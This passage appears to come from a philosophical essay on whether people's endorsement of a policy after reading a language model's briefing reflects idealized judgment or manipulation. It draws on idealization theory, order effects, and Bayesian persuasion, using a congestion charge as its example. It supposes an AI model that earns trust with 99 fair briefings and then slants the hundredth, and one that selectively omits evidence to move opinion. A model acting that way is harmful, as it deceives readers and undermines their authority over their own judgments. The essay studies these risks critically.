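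Human writers aren't necessarily independent of the predictor, however. They may have read the same reports it learned from, and if most transport experts favor congestion charges, both may lean the same way. Organizers can reduce this risk by using several teams with different outlooks, such as transport economists, a drivers' association, local shop owners and an environmental group. Each team would try to write a fair briefing, and the organizers would randomly assign each resident one of the briefings.

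Using several teams also improves the estimate of drift across many questions. In the multi-arm design, organizers split the independent arm into halves so that chance differences between participants don't create a false slope. But if both halves read the same briefing, its slant affects both and can still create one. If the slants have a standard deviation of 5 points and the predictor's true errors have a standard deviation of 10, a predictor with no influence would appear to have a drift of 0.2. Giving each half a briefing from a different team solves this, as long as the teams' slants are unrelated.

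The teams should finish their drafts before the organizers reveal the forecast or the predictor's briefing. People with opposing views can then check each draft, as in a deliberative poll. They should be able to correct errors and add missing facts, but not remove a true and relevant fact because it hurts their side. Otherwise, opponents of the congestion charge could veto any mention of the law that reserves the charge's revenue for buses.

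A deliberative poll usually combines these views into one agreed text, which is cheaper and gives every participant the same information, but separate texts show how much the choice of author matters. Suppose support is 50%, 53%, 57% and 60% after the four teams' briefings. The average is 55%, and if the teams are like a random sample of careful writers, the margin of error is about 7 points. The 70% forecast is clearly too high, and so is the 67% support that followed the predictor's briefing. But if a rival model had forecast 58%, the organizers couldn't call it wrong, because that is only 3 points above the average, and the results after the human-written briefings vary by more than that.

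## Whether endorsement after accurate information counts as idealization

Ana opposed the congestion charge until she learned from a language model's briefing that the law reserves the money for buses instead of the general budget. She corrected a factual mistake and wouldn't want to go back to her old view. It seems odd to distrust her new view just because a model wrote the briefing.

An *idealization* is a change in conditions, such as better information, that gives a person's resulting judgment more authority as their own. The argument that Ana's change was an idealization has three premises:

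1. A judgment formed with more of the relevant truths has more authority.
2. The model's briefing gave Ana relevant truths.
3. Ana changed her mind because of those truths.

If all three hold, her new judgment is closer to the ideal than her old one, no matter who wrote the text. The argument works well for Ana, but it gets weaker when a briefing does more than correct a single mistake.

### Full information as the ideal

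Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on all the relevant information available. He wanted only the information to influence the desire, not loaded language or the prestige of whoever supplied it. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton defined a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. This can differ from what the fully informed person would want for their own use. For example, a fully informed person already knows when a film starts and has no wish to look it up, as crazy88 and a co-author point out in a post on the forum LessWrong. But that person would want their less informed self to look it up.

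These are theories of what is good for a person, but the same reasoning applies to opinions about policy. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) shows that it is also hard to stop at correcting false beliefs. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely and would love a cat, but the idea has never occurred to him. Someone else knows that opera might enrich their life but has no desire to go until they have heard some. Another person would love being a singer if they got over their shyness. Each seems to be missing something good, so the ideal expands from true beliefs to full information, then to experience, and finally to different personality traits. The result is an almost godlike observer who has tried every outlook. Noggle quotes another philosopher who responds "So what?" to learning what such an observer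 would want.

Noggle's solution is to separate the central concerns that make someone who they are from more peripheral ones. Ana's change easily passes this test if she cares about public transport, because the new information helped her act on a concern she already had.

*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) raises a more basic problem. If a person's desires determine what is good for them, with no independent truth to track, it is unclear why informed desires should count for more than their actual ones. Enoch compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because a charged watch shows the real time more accurately. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong.

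The best reply is that the information is meant to give people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. Sobel argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that a desire that depends on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing as it is. The independent fact to get right is what the option would be like, not how good it is. Ana, for example, had opposed a charge that would fund general spending, which nobody was proposing. A blog post, *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), adds that if every moral attitude were automatically right for whoever held it, moral progress would be impossible and reflection unnecessary. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply seems sufficient for cases like Ana's.

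### More truths can lead away from the ideal

Even if full information is the ideal, learning more doesn't always bring a person closer to the judgment they would reach with all the facts. Suppose a resident scores each fact by how strongly it counts for or against the charge. Faster buses score +2, the burden on low-income drivers scores −3, and the law reserving the money for buses scores +2. With all three facts the total is +1, so the resident would support the charge. If they know only about the faster buses, they also support it. If they then learn about the burden but not the law, the total falls to −1 and they oppose it.

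On average, an extra truth should help a careful reasoner if nobody chose it for its effect. But a briefing's author chooses which truths to include, so we can't assume that accurate information helps regardless of who wrote it. Ana's reasons for supporting the charge would have been exactly as good if she had found the same text in a library. The author still matters, because the author's choices explain why she read these truths and not others.

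*Idealization in Moral Understanding* raises a different doubt that more understanding is always better. A person who understands a moral question deeply also feels the force of the outweighed reasons, which can make it harder to do the right thing. This is less of a problem for a survey, which only records what people think.

### The same fact in different words

People take in facts through words, numbers or pictures, and David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that different ways of representing the same facts can move people differently. A charge that takes 3% of a driver's $20,000 annual income costs $600 a year, or $2.40 per working day. All three figures are accurate, but the last sounds much smaller. Brandt's requirement that people think about the facts vividly doesn't settle which figure to use, since any of them can be vivid.

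One reply is to give people every version of the information. A resident who sees that $2.40 a day and $600 a year are the same amount can correct for the difference in how they sound. They still have to decide how much $600 matters to someone on that income, which they can't work out by arithmetic.

Differences in presentation aren't always distortions, either. The economists Graeber and Ortoleva propose that reference points affect choices because they give useful comparisons to people who are unsure how to value something. A low-income driver's payment of 3% of income looks like a heavy burden next to the 0.5% that high-income drivers pay. The same payment, expressed as $600, looks lighter next to the $3,000 a year that the driver might spend on running a car. Readers can learn something from both comparisons, and the author decides which one to include.

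Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a related limit in Railton's account. What my fully informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. The means of communication is therefore part of the ideal, so it is harder to treat a briefing as a neutral channel.

A briefing's wording also makes it harder to tell whether people changed their minds because of its facts. An organizer could give some residents the same facts in a plain list by another writer. If they reached the same judgment as people who read the model's prose, the facts probably caused the change. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbot users and search users shifted by similar amounts, which is mild evidence that this is often the case.

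### Perspectives that one person can't combine

Before defending idealization against Enoch, Sobel called the full-information approach "unworkable". In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that a person may have to experience some lives to judge them, and that one experience can rule out another. Someone who has kissed many people can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as their first. A person could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from this new perspective may be very different from living it. The informed person's views may also change over time, and it is unclear which views should be decisive.

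In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that the judge would also need to try different personalities and outlooks, and questions whether the judgments of someone so changed would have any authority for the original person. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates them, so a full-information account can include those ideals.

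Other replies accept a less perfect judge. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong review of this literature, describes Stephen Campbell's view that a ranking of lives, like everyday rankings, can be accurate without being perfectly precise. One commenter there suggests that when equally informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, the lives may be incomparable. The post that crazy88 co-wrote proposes simulating versions of a person who developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. It argues that this would avoid at least three of Sobel's four objections. The parliament is supposed to estimate what someone values, not define it, so some error is acceptable. But when the versions are evenly split, the voting rule could determine the result.

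Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against proposals like Yudkowsky's, which extrapolate people into much wiser versions of themselves. They matter less for a forecast of what residents would think after a weekend of reading. Residents can form a reasonable opinion on a congestion charge without experiencing several different lives, although someone who drives every day may struggle to imagine depending on the bus.

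### Two orders, two stable judgments

Another problem can arise after only a weekend of reading. Ben cares about people on low incomes and has no view on the charge. He will learn three facts: the charge makes buses faster, the law reserves the money for buses, and low-income drivers pay six times as large a share of their income as high-income drivers do.

If Ben reads about the buses first, he sees the charge as a way to pay for transport that many poor people use. When he then learns about the burden on low-income drivers, he treats it as a flaw that a discount could fix. If he reads about the burden first, he sees the charge as a tax that falls hardest on the poor. He then welcomes the better buses but thinks the city should pay for them another way.

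Suppose each of the two bus facts is worth +2 to him and the burden is worth −4, but once he leans one way, he halves the weight of facts on the other side.

| How Ben weighs the facts | Faster buses | Money for buses | Burden on low-income drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading about buses first | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2, supports |
| After reading about the burden first | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2, opposes |
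| Full weight for every fact | +2 | +2 | −4 | 0, undecided |

Both judgments are stable, because Ben would reach the same answer if he went over everything again with the weights he now has. In either case he knows the same three facts and believes nothing false.

One could object that giving half weight to the other side is a bias an ideal reader wouldn't have. But without the bias, Ben's total is zero, so correcting it doesn't reveal a judgment that was there all along. The objection is stronger if the burden is worth −3. The order would still determine which side Ben ends up on, but full weights would give +1, and he could conclude that opposing the charge was a mistake.

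The answer depends on whether Ben's unequal weights are an error. They are if he opposes the charge because he has half forgotten the bus facts. But if he has concluded that good services don't excuse an unfair tax, the weights express a value, and it is hard to say what he got wrong.

Sobel's reply to Enoch includes a test for finding someone's favorite ice cream, in which the tester varies the order of the flavors so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. This works because the aim is to find out what each flavor tastes like, and toothpaste interferes with that. Varying the order in which Ben gets the facts would reveal that his judgment depends on the order, but it wouldn't show which order distorts his judgment.

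Order can affect real decisions. In the field experiments in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues changed the order in which customers chose the features of tailor-made suits and cars. This affected how often customers accepted the default option, which changed the suits they designed and the cars they bought, including the price. That could reflect tiredness more than a change in values. Farrar and colleagues' experiment in Connecticut is more reassuring, since attitudes to revenue sharing moved about as far whether groups discussed it first or second. But that experiment varied the order of two topics rather than the order of facts about a single topic.

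Organizers can't put the same resident through both orders from a fresh start, but they can assign the orders at random. If support is 60% when the buses come first and 50% when the burden comes first, then, sampling error aside, at least 10% of residents would have answered differently after the other order. The share could be higher, because residents whom the order affects in opposite ways may cancel each other out.

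### Discovering, constructing and selecting a judgment

Ana and Ben need different standards of accuracy. Any fair briefing that mentioned the law would have led Ana to support the charge, so a forecaster can *discover* her judgment in advance. Many residents have no such judgment beforehand. They may work out how to weigh better buses against fairness to drivers only while they read, and so *construct* a judgment. Ben's values and the facts allow two stable judgments, and whoever chooses the order of the facts *selects* between them.

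| | What the forecast is about | When it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The judgment that any fair briefing would lead to | It matches results across different independent briefings |
| Construction | The judgment that a particular process would produce | It matches the result of the process it names |
| Selection | The several judgments a person could stably reach | It lists them correctly, or says which briefing leads to which |

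Construction and discovery can overlap. If every fair process would lead residents to construct the same judgment, a forecaster can treat it as a discovery. Someone like Ben also constructs his judgment, but which one he constructs depends on the order the author chose.

Selection changes how the city should interpret the errors. Suppose 50% of residents would support the charge whatever order the facts came in, 30% would oppose it in any order, and 20% are like Ben, whose answer depends on the order. Informed support could then be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so there is no single correct level for the model to predict. That range includes the 55% after the independent briefing, the 67% after the model's briefing, and the forecast of 70%. The study is still self-confirming, but the 15-point error no longer shows that the model misunderstood the residents, because it may show only that the model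 and the human writers presented the facts differently.

Order dependence doesn't make every forecast equally good, since a forecast of 80% would be wrong whatever the order. The most informative forecast would be that half of residents support the charge, 30% oppose it, and the rest could go either way. Like the sets of self-consistent answers that Heitzig's oracles report, it would leave the choice open. The organizers would need several briefings to check it.

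### Influence by good reasons

When people reflect, they let reasons influence them. A study that removed all influence would get the same 45% support as the first survey, the uninformed opinion that the city wanted to get beyond. On this view, aiming for a briefing with no effect makes no sense, and some of the model's 12-point influence may be the effect that reflection is meant to have.

The organizers could estimate how much of the difference in support comes from facts that the human writers missed. After the writers finish the independent briefing, the organizers could have them write a second version that adds, in their own words, any relevant facts that only the model had included. Suppose support is 55% after the original version, 63% after the expanded one, and 67% after the model's briefing. Then 8 of the 12 points came from facts that the human writers had missed, such as the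 law on bus funding. The other 4 came from differences in wording, order and emphasis, or from things the model left out.

There is a good case for counting the 8 points as idealization. Residents who changed their minds for this reason are in Ana's position, and it would be unreasonable to hide the law from them just to avoid influencing the results. But the study still shouldn't credit the model with predicting what they would have concluded without its help.

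It is hard to say which reasons are good without looking at the conclusions they lead to. A reasonable standard is that a good reason is true, bears on something the person already cares about, and still persuades them after they have heard the other side. Ana's reason meets this standard, but so do Ben's in either order, so both of his briefings pass even though they lead him to opposite conclusions. Ben would be content with either conclusion, so asking him afterward wouldn't reveal whether the briefing's author had chosen the order to produce it.

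## Whether accurate information can manipulate

Suppose whoever wrote Ben's briefing put the buses first because that order wins more support for the congestion charge. Every sentence is true and Ben is content with his conclusion, but many people would say that the writer manipulated him. Manipulation is influence that changes a judgment in a way that wrongs the person or undercuts the judgment's authority. Philosophers disagree about how to define it more exactly, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that no definition may work.

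### Three authors of the same text

Summary A, the earlier summary of another city's charge, was accurate but left out the burden on low-income drivers. Suppose three authors each write that same summary, word for word.

- The advocate thinks the burden on low-income drivers is important and leaves it out to win support for the charge.
- The believer sincerely thinks the burden is too small to matter.
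- The optimizer writes many drafts and keeps the one that wins the most support, without caring why it works.

On one common view, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. None of the three authors does this, because their readers think about true and relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this definition also excludes guilt trips and nagging. It describes an influential alternative by Daniel Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

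Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as an attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal state. Ideally, people attend to every belief that is true and relevant, and to no others. A writer can therefore manipulate readers with true but irrelevant facts, or by deliberately omitting a relevant one, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of its donors' money goes to overhead. Noggle judges relevance by the writer's own view, so someone who sincerely misdirects people isn't manipulating them, just as someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying.

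In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk calls manipulation careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk switches to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

| Account | Advocate | Believer | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
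| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the omission is hard to discover | Yes, if the omission is hard to discover | Yes, if the omission is hard to discover |
| Leading people away from an ideal (Noggle) | Yes | No | Only if the optimizer considers the burden relevant |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Only if any text that worked would have done | No | Yes |

Klenk's account fits the optimizer best. It is less convincing for the advocate, who may really want readers to see the good reasons for the charge while hiding the reasons against it.

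The three groups of readers have the same text and the same gap in their knowledge, so it would be odd if the believer's readers had a more authoritative judgment just because their author meant well. Klenk distinguishes manipulative action from being manipulated, and the account defines only the first. For reflective endorsement, the reader's position matters more. Good intentions can excuse the author, but the readers still don't know about the low-income drivers.

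### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate each other without bypassing or damaging anyone's reasoning. In one example, a doctor doesn't want a 90-year-old patient to have an expensive treatment. The patient wants every treatment available, so he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it rather than that 90% do. Both statements are true, but the one he chooses makes her turn the treatment down.

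A defender of the traditional view can reply that the doctor exploited a flaw in her reasoning, since by her own values she should have accepted. Gorin therefore offers cases without that flaw. A presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them well, wins, and then pursues the climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were right and her arguments for them were sound. In another case, someone gives you honest advice and sound arguments for two months so that you will believe a big lie later, but has to leave the country before telling it.

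Green hid her real priority from voters, but hiding it was only useful because her arguments worked, which is a reason not to blame the concealment alone. A model could do something similar by writing fair briefings on 99 topics, then relying on the trust it had earned when it slanted the hundredth. Someone who checked the first 99 for errors and omissions would find nothing wrong.

Having to choose some wording doesn't justify selective wording, though authors sometimes defend it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people. This doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a briefing has to put something first, but that doesn't justify choosing the order that wins the most support.

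### A rational reader who knows the rule

Information can serve its author's interests even when readers reason perfectly and know what the author is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly.

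The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of innocent ones. The judge knows this. For every 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's estimate of guilt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

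The judge convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty. When her estimate of guilt is exactly 50%, convicting and acquitting are equally good for her, and by assumption she convicts. Her average estimate is still 30% (60% of cases at 50%, and 40% at zero), as it must be for anyone who reasons correctly from a known rule. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision depends only on whether her estimate reaches 50%. She would have acquitted at her original 30%, so the prosecutor loses nothing when evidence of innocence lowers her estimate to zero.

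The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent people. With it, she is right about 30 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 in total. An investigation that always revealed the truth would make her right every time, but would give the prosecutor only 30 convictions.

Suppose a model writes briefings on 100 policies, of which 30 would benefit the city, and chooses what to investigate as the prosecutor does. Residents who support any policy with at least a 50% chance of being beneficial would support 60 of them, although nobody had lied or reasoned badly. Researchers who only asked residents whether they support each policy would find a large change. If they also asked how likely each policy was to benefit the city, the average answer would be the same as before.

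That limit on beliefs disappears when readers don't know the rule. If the judge wrongly thought that investigations point to guilt only when the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor could design one that always pointed to guilt and get all 100 people convicted.

An accurate briefing can mislead readers who don't know how its evidence was chosen. Suppose there are ten studies of congestion charges, each with a 70% chance of a favorable result if charges work and a 40% chance if they don't. A resident who thinks there's a 50% chance that charges work reads an accurate briefing on three favorable studies. If she assumes that the author picked them at random, her confidence that charges work should rise to 84%. If she knows that the author reports three favorable studies whenever there are at least three, it should rise only to 55%, because an author with ten studies to choose from could usually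 find three favorable ones even if charges don't work.

Bayesian persuasion gives the sender more power to commit to a rule than other models of communication do (Kamenica, 2019). A language model may follow a fairly consistent rule about what to include, but nobody has written that rule down for the model's readers. Organizers could estimate the rule by giving the model many sets of evidence, some favorable to a policy and some not, and recording which findings it leaves out. They could then tell residents, for example, that the model usually omits effects on low-income groups.

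### Reasons or deference

Even when a briefing contains good reasons, something else may change readers' minds. They may *defer*, accepting a conclusion because of who or what recommends it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, which reports three experiments with UK adults. The experiments used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to your uncle for $200.

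In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some thought it came from a philosopher, whom they rated as more reliable than the AI, but this made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced them. In the second, 490 people asked a chatbot for help with other problems before getting its advice on a dilemma. It gave about half of them useless answers, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people thought much less of the chatbot, but its later advice influenced them about as much as it did the others.

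The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option.

| What came with the recommendation | Average movement toward it, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 6.9 points |
| Absurd reasons, such as laptops becoming sentient | −6.9 points |

The first figure follows from the averages Landes and colleagues report. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. They conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and stop when something is obviously wrong with it.

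This is decent evidence of deference, but it doesn't show that reasons have no effect, because the experiment could have missed a modest one. The good reasons were also fairly obvious, such as the usefulness of an extra $100, and the version without reasons still included both prices. People can learn things from a briefing that they couldn't have worked out themselves, like the law on bus funding. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts make chatbots more persuasive also suggests that content matters more for policy than for familiar moral dilemmas.

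Most briefings don't recommend anything, but readers still have to defer to the author about what is relevant. To test whether readers defer to a recommendation, organizers could tell one group only that the model recommends the charge. If this raised support as much as the full briefing did, the facts in the briefing probably contributed little.

### Four tests of legitimate influence

One proposed test is whether people would keep their new view after learning how the author chose the text. The advocate's readers might change their minds if they learned about the low-income drivers. But some manipulation works even when the person recognizes it. Klenk uses Anne Barnhill's example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing but still feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Disclosure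 can also make people discount good arguments, as a warning about a chatbot's aims might.

Another test is whether readers would keep their view after reading an equally well-argued brief for the other side. This test would catch Summary A, because an opponent would mention the low-income drivers. The test doesn't work when both sides want to avoid the same subject. Suppose a property tax could pay for better buses without any charge. Supporters of the charge don't mention the tax because it competes with their proposal, and opponents don't mention it because most of them own homes. Residents could read both briefs, keep their views, and never hear of an option that many of them would prefer. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* analyzes what interested parties reveal when the reader has other sources, and finds that they reveal more in some settings and less in others.

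A third possible test is whether people would have reached the same view if someone else had written the briefing. The independent arm of a validation study measures this, and it works well for detecting influence. But if human writers would have left out the law on bus funding, the test would wrongly classify Ana as manipulated, because her new view depends on the model even though the model changed it by correcting her mistake.

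Whether a view lasts is an even less reliable guide. Ana might go back to opposing the charge within a month simply because she forgot about the law. Ben might keep a view for years that he formed because of the order of three facts. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, treat persistence as a warning sign. They say people "offload" a belief to an AI when its output helps cause the belief, they act on the belief, and it lasts and guides other decisions. They add that people can feel they formed such a belief independently.

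Ben could pass all four tests even though the author chose the order to win support. He might not mind learning why the author put the buses first, and he might read the opposing brief through his existing outlook. Another author might happen to choose the same order, and Ben's view might never fade.

### When the process produces its own approval

Asking Ben whether he approves of how he reached his view faces the regress objection, because the briefing may have shaped his answer to that question too. Asking whether he endorses that answer raises the same problem.

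In an extreme example from *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, psychologists erase Sally's values while she sleeps and replace them with those of a man named Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor, which surprises her because she remembers her old self. On reflection, she finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly and sees no good reason not to act on it. Her approval is sincere, but it comes from the same procedure as the desire, so it is not evidence about whether the procedure was acceptable.

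One reply is that a briefing changes a person much less than the psychologists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the global kind, which reprograms most of a person's mind. After reading about congestion charges, residents still have nearly all their old values and can use them to judge the briefing. This reply is good for a single session but weaker for people who have relied on similar models for years, since those models may have influenced the values they would use to judge it.

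Before anyone reads the briefing, organizers can also ask residents whether they would accept a text that a model had written and nobody else had checked. The briefing can't have influenced that answer. Organizers could also describe the author's method to people who haven't read the briefing and ask whether the method is fair. If 60% of them approve, compared with 80% of those who have read it, reading the briefing raised approval by 20 points. Some of that increase may be justified, because readers know more about the text's quality.

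Neither method ends the regress completely. Residents' earlier standards came from parents, schools and newspapers that they didn't choose either. But everyone's standards come from somewhere, so it is unreasonable to require standards that don't. It is enough that the people who judge a briefing got their standards from sources other than that briefing and its author.

### Influence without intentions

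The optimizer can be an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that tries out different versions of a website and keeps those that make people more likely to vote for a certain candidate. The website could end up with features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A developer who keeps whichever versions of a model appear most accurate in validation studies could select for slanted briefings in the same way.

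On Noggle's 1996 account, accurate information can't manipulate readers unless someone intends to lead them astray. Human cases cast doubt on this requirement. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and giving them seems manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend that effect. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a manipulator to want a certain result and be reckless about how they get it.

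Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the manipulation lies in the designer's failure to take enough care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes focusing on non-accidental influence, which can include the output of recommendation systems and generative AI. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that people with no bad intentions may unwittingly manipulate others when they use generative AI. An organizer could do this by asking a model for a fair briefing and handing it out unchecked.

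In a validation study, the developer and the organizers are the most sensible parties to hold responsible, because they can check and change the briefing. If a model leaves out low-income drivers only because its training data rarely mentioned them, "manipulation" seems too strong a word. The word fits better if the organizers learn of the omission and use the briefing anyway because they like the result.

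Developers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI needs a clear public framework for how it should behave, and the company's *Model Spec* (2025) is its version of one. The spec's goals include empowering users and preventing serious harm, and it tells models to follow a chain of command when goals conflict. These goals are too broad to settle whether Summary A is acceptable, since a briefing can give users useful information and still leave out the low-income drivers. OpenAI also says in the document that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. Even with a precise rule against selective omission, the organizers would therefore still have to check the briefing against the evidence the model had.
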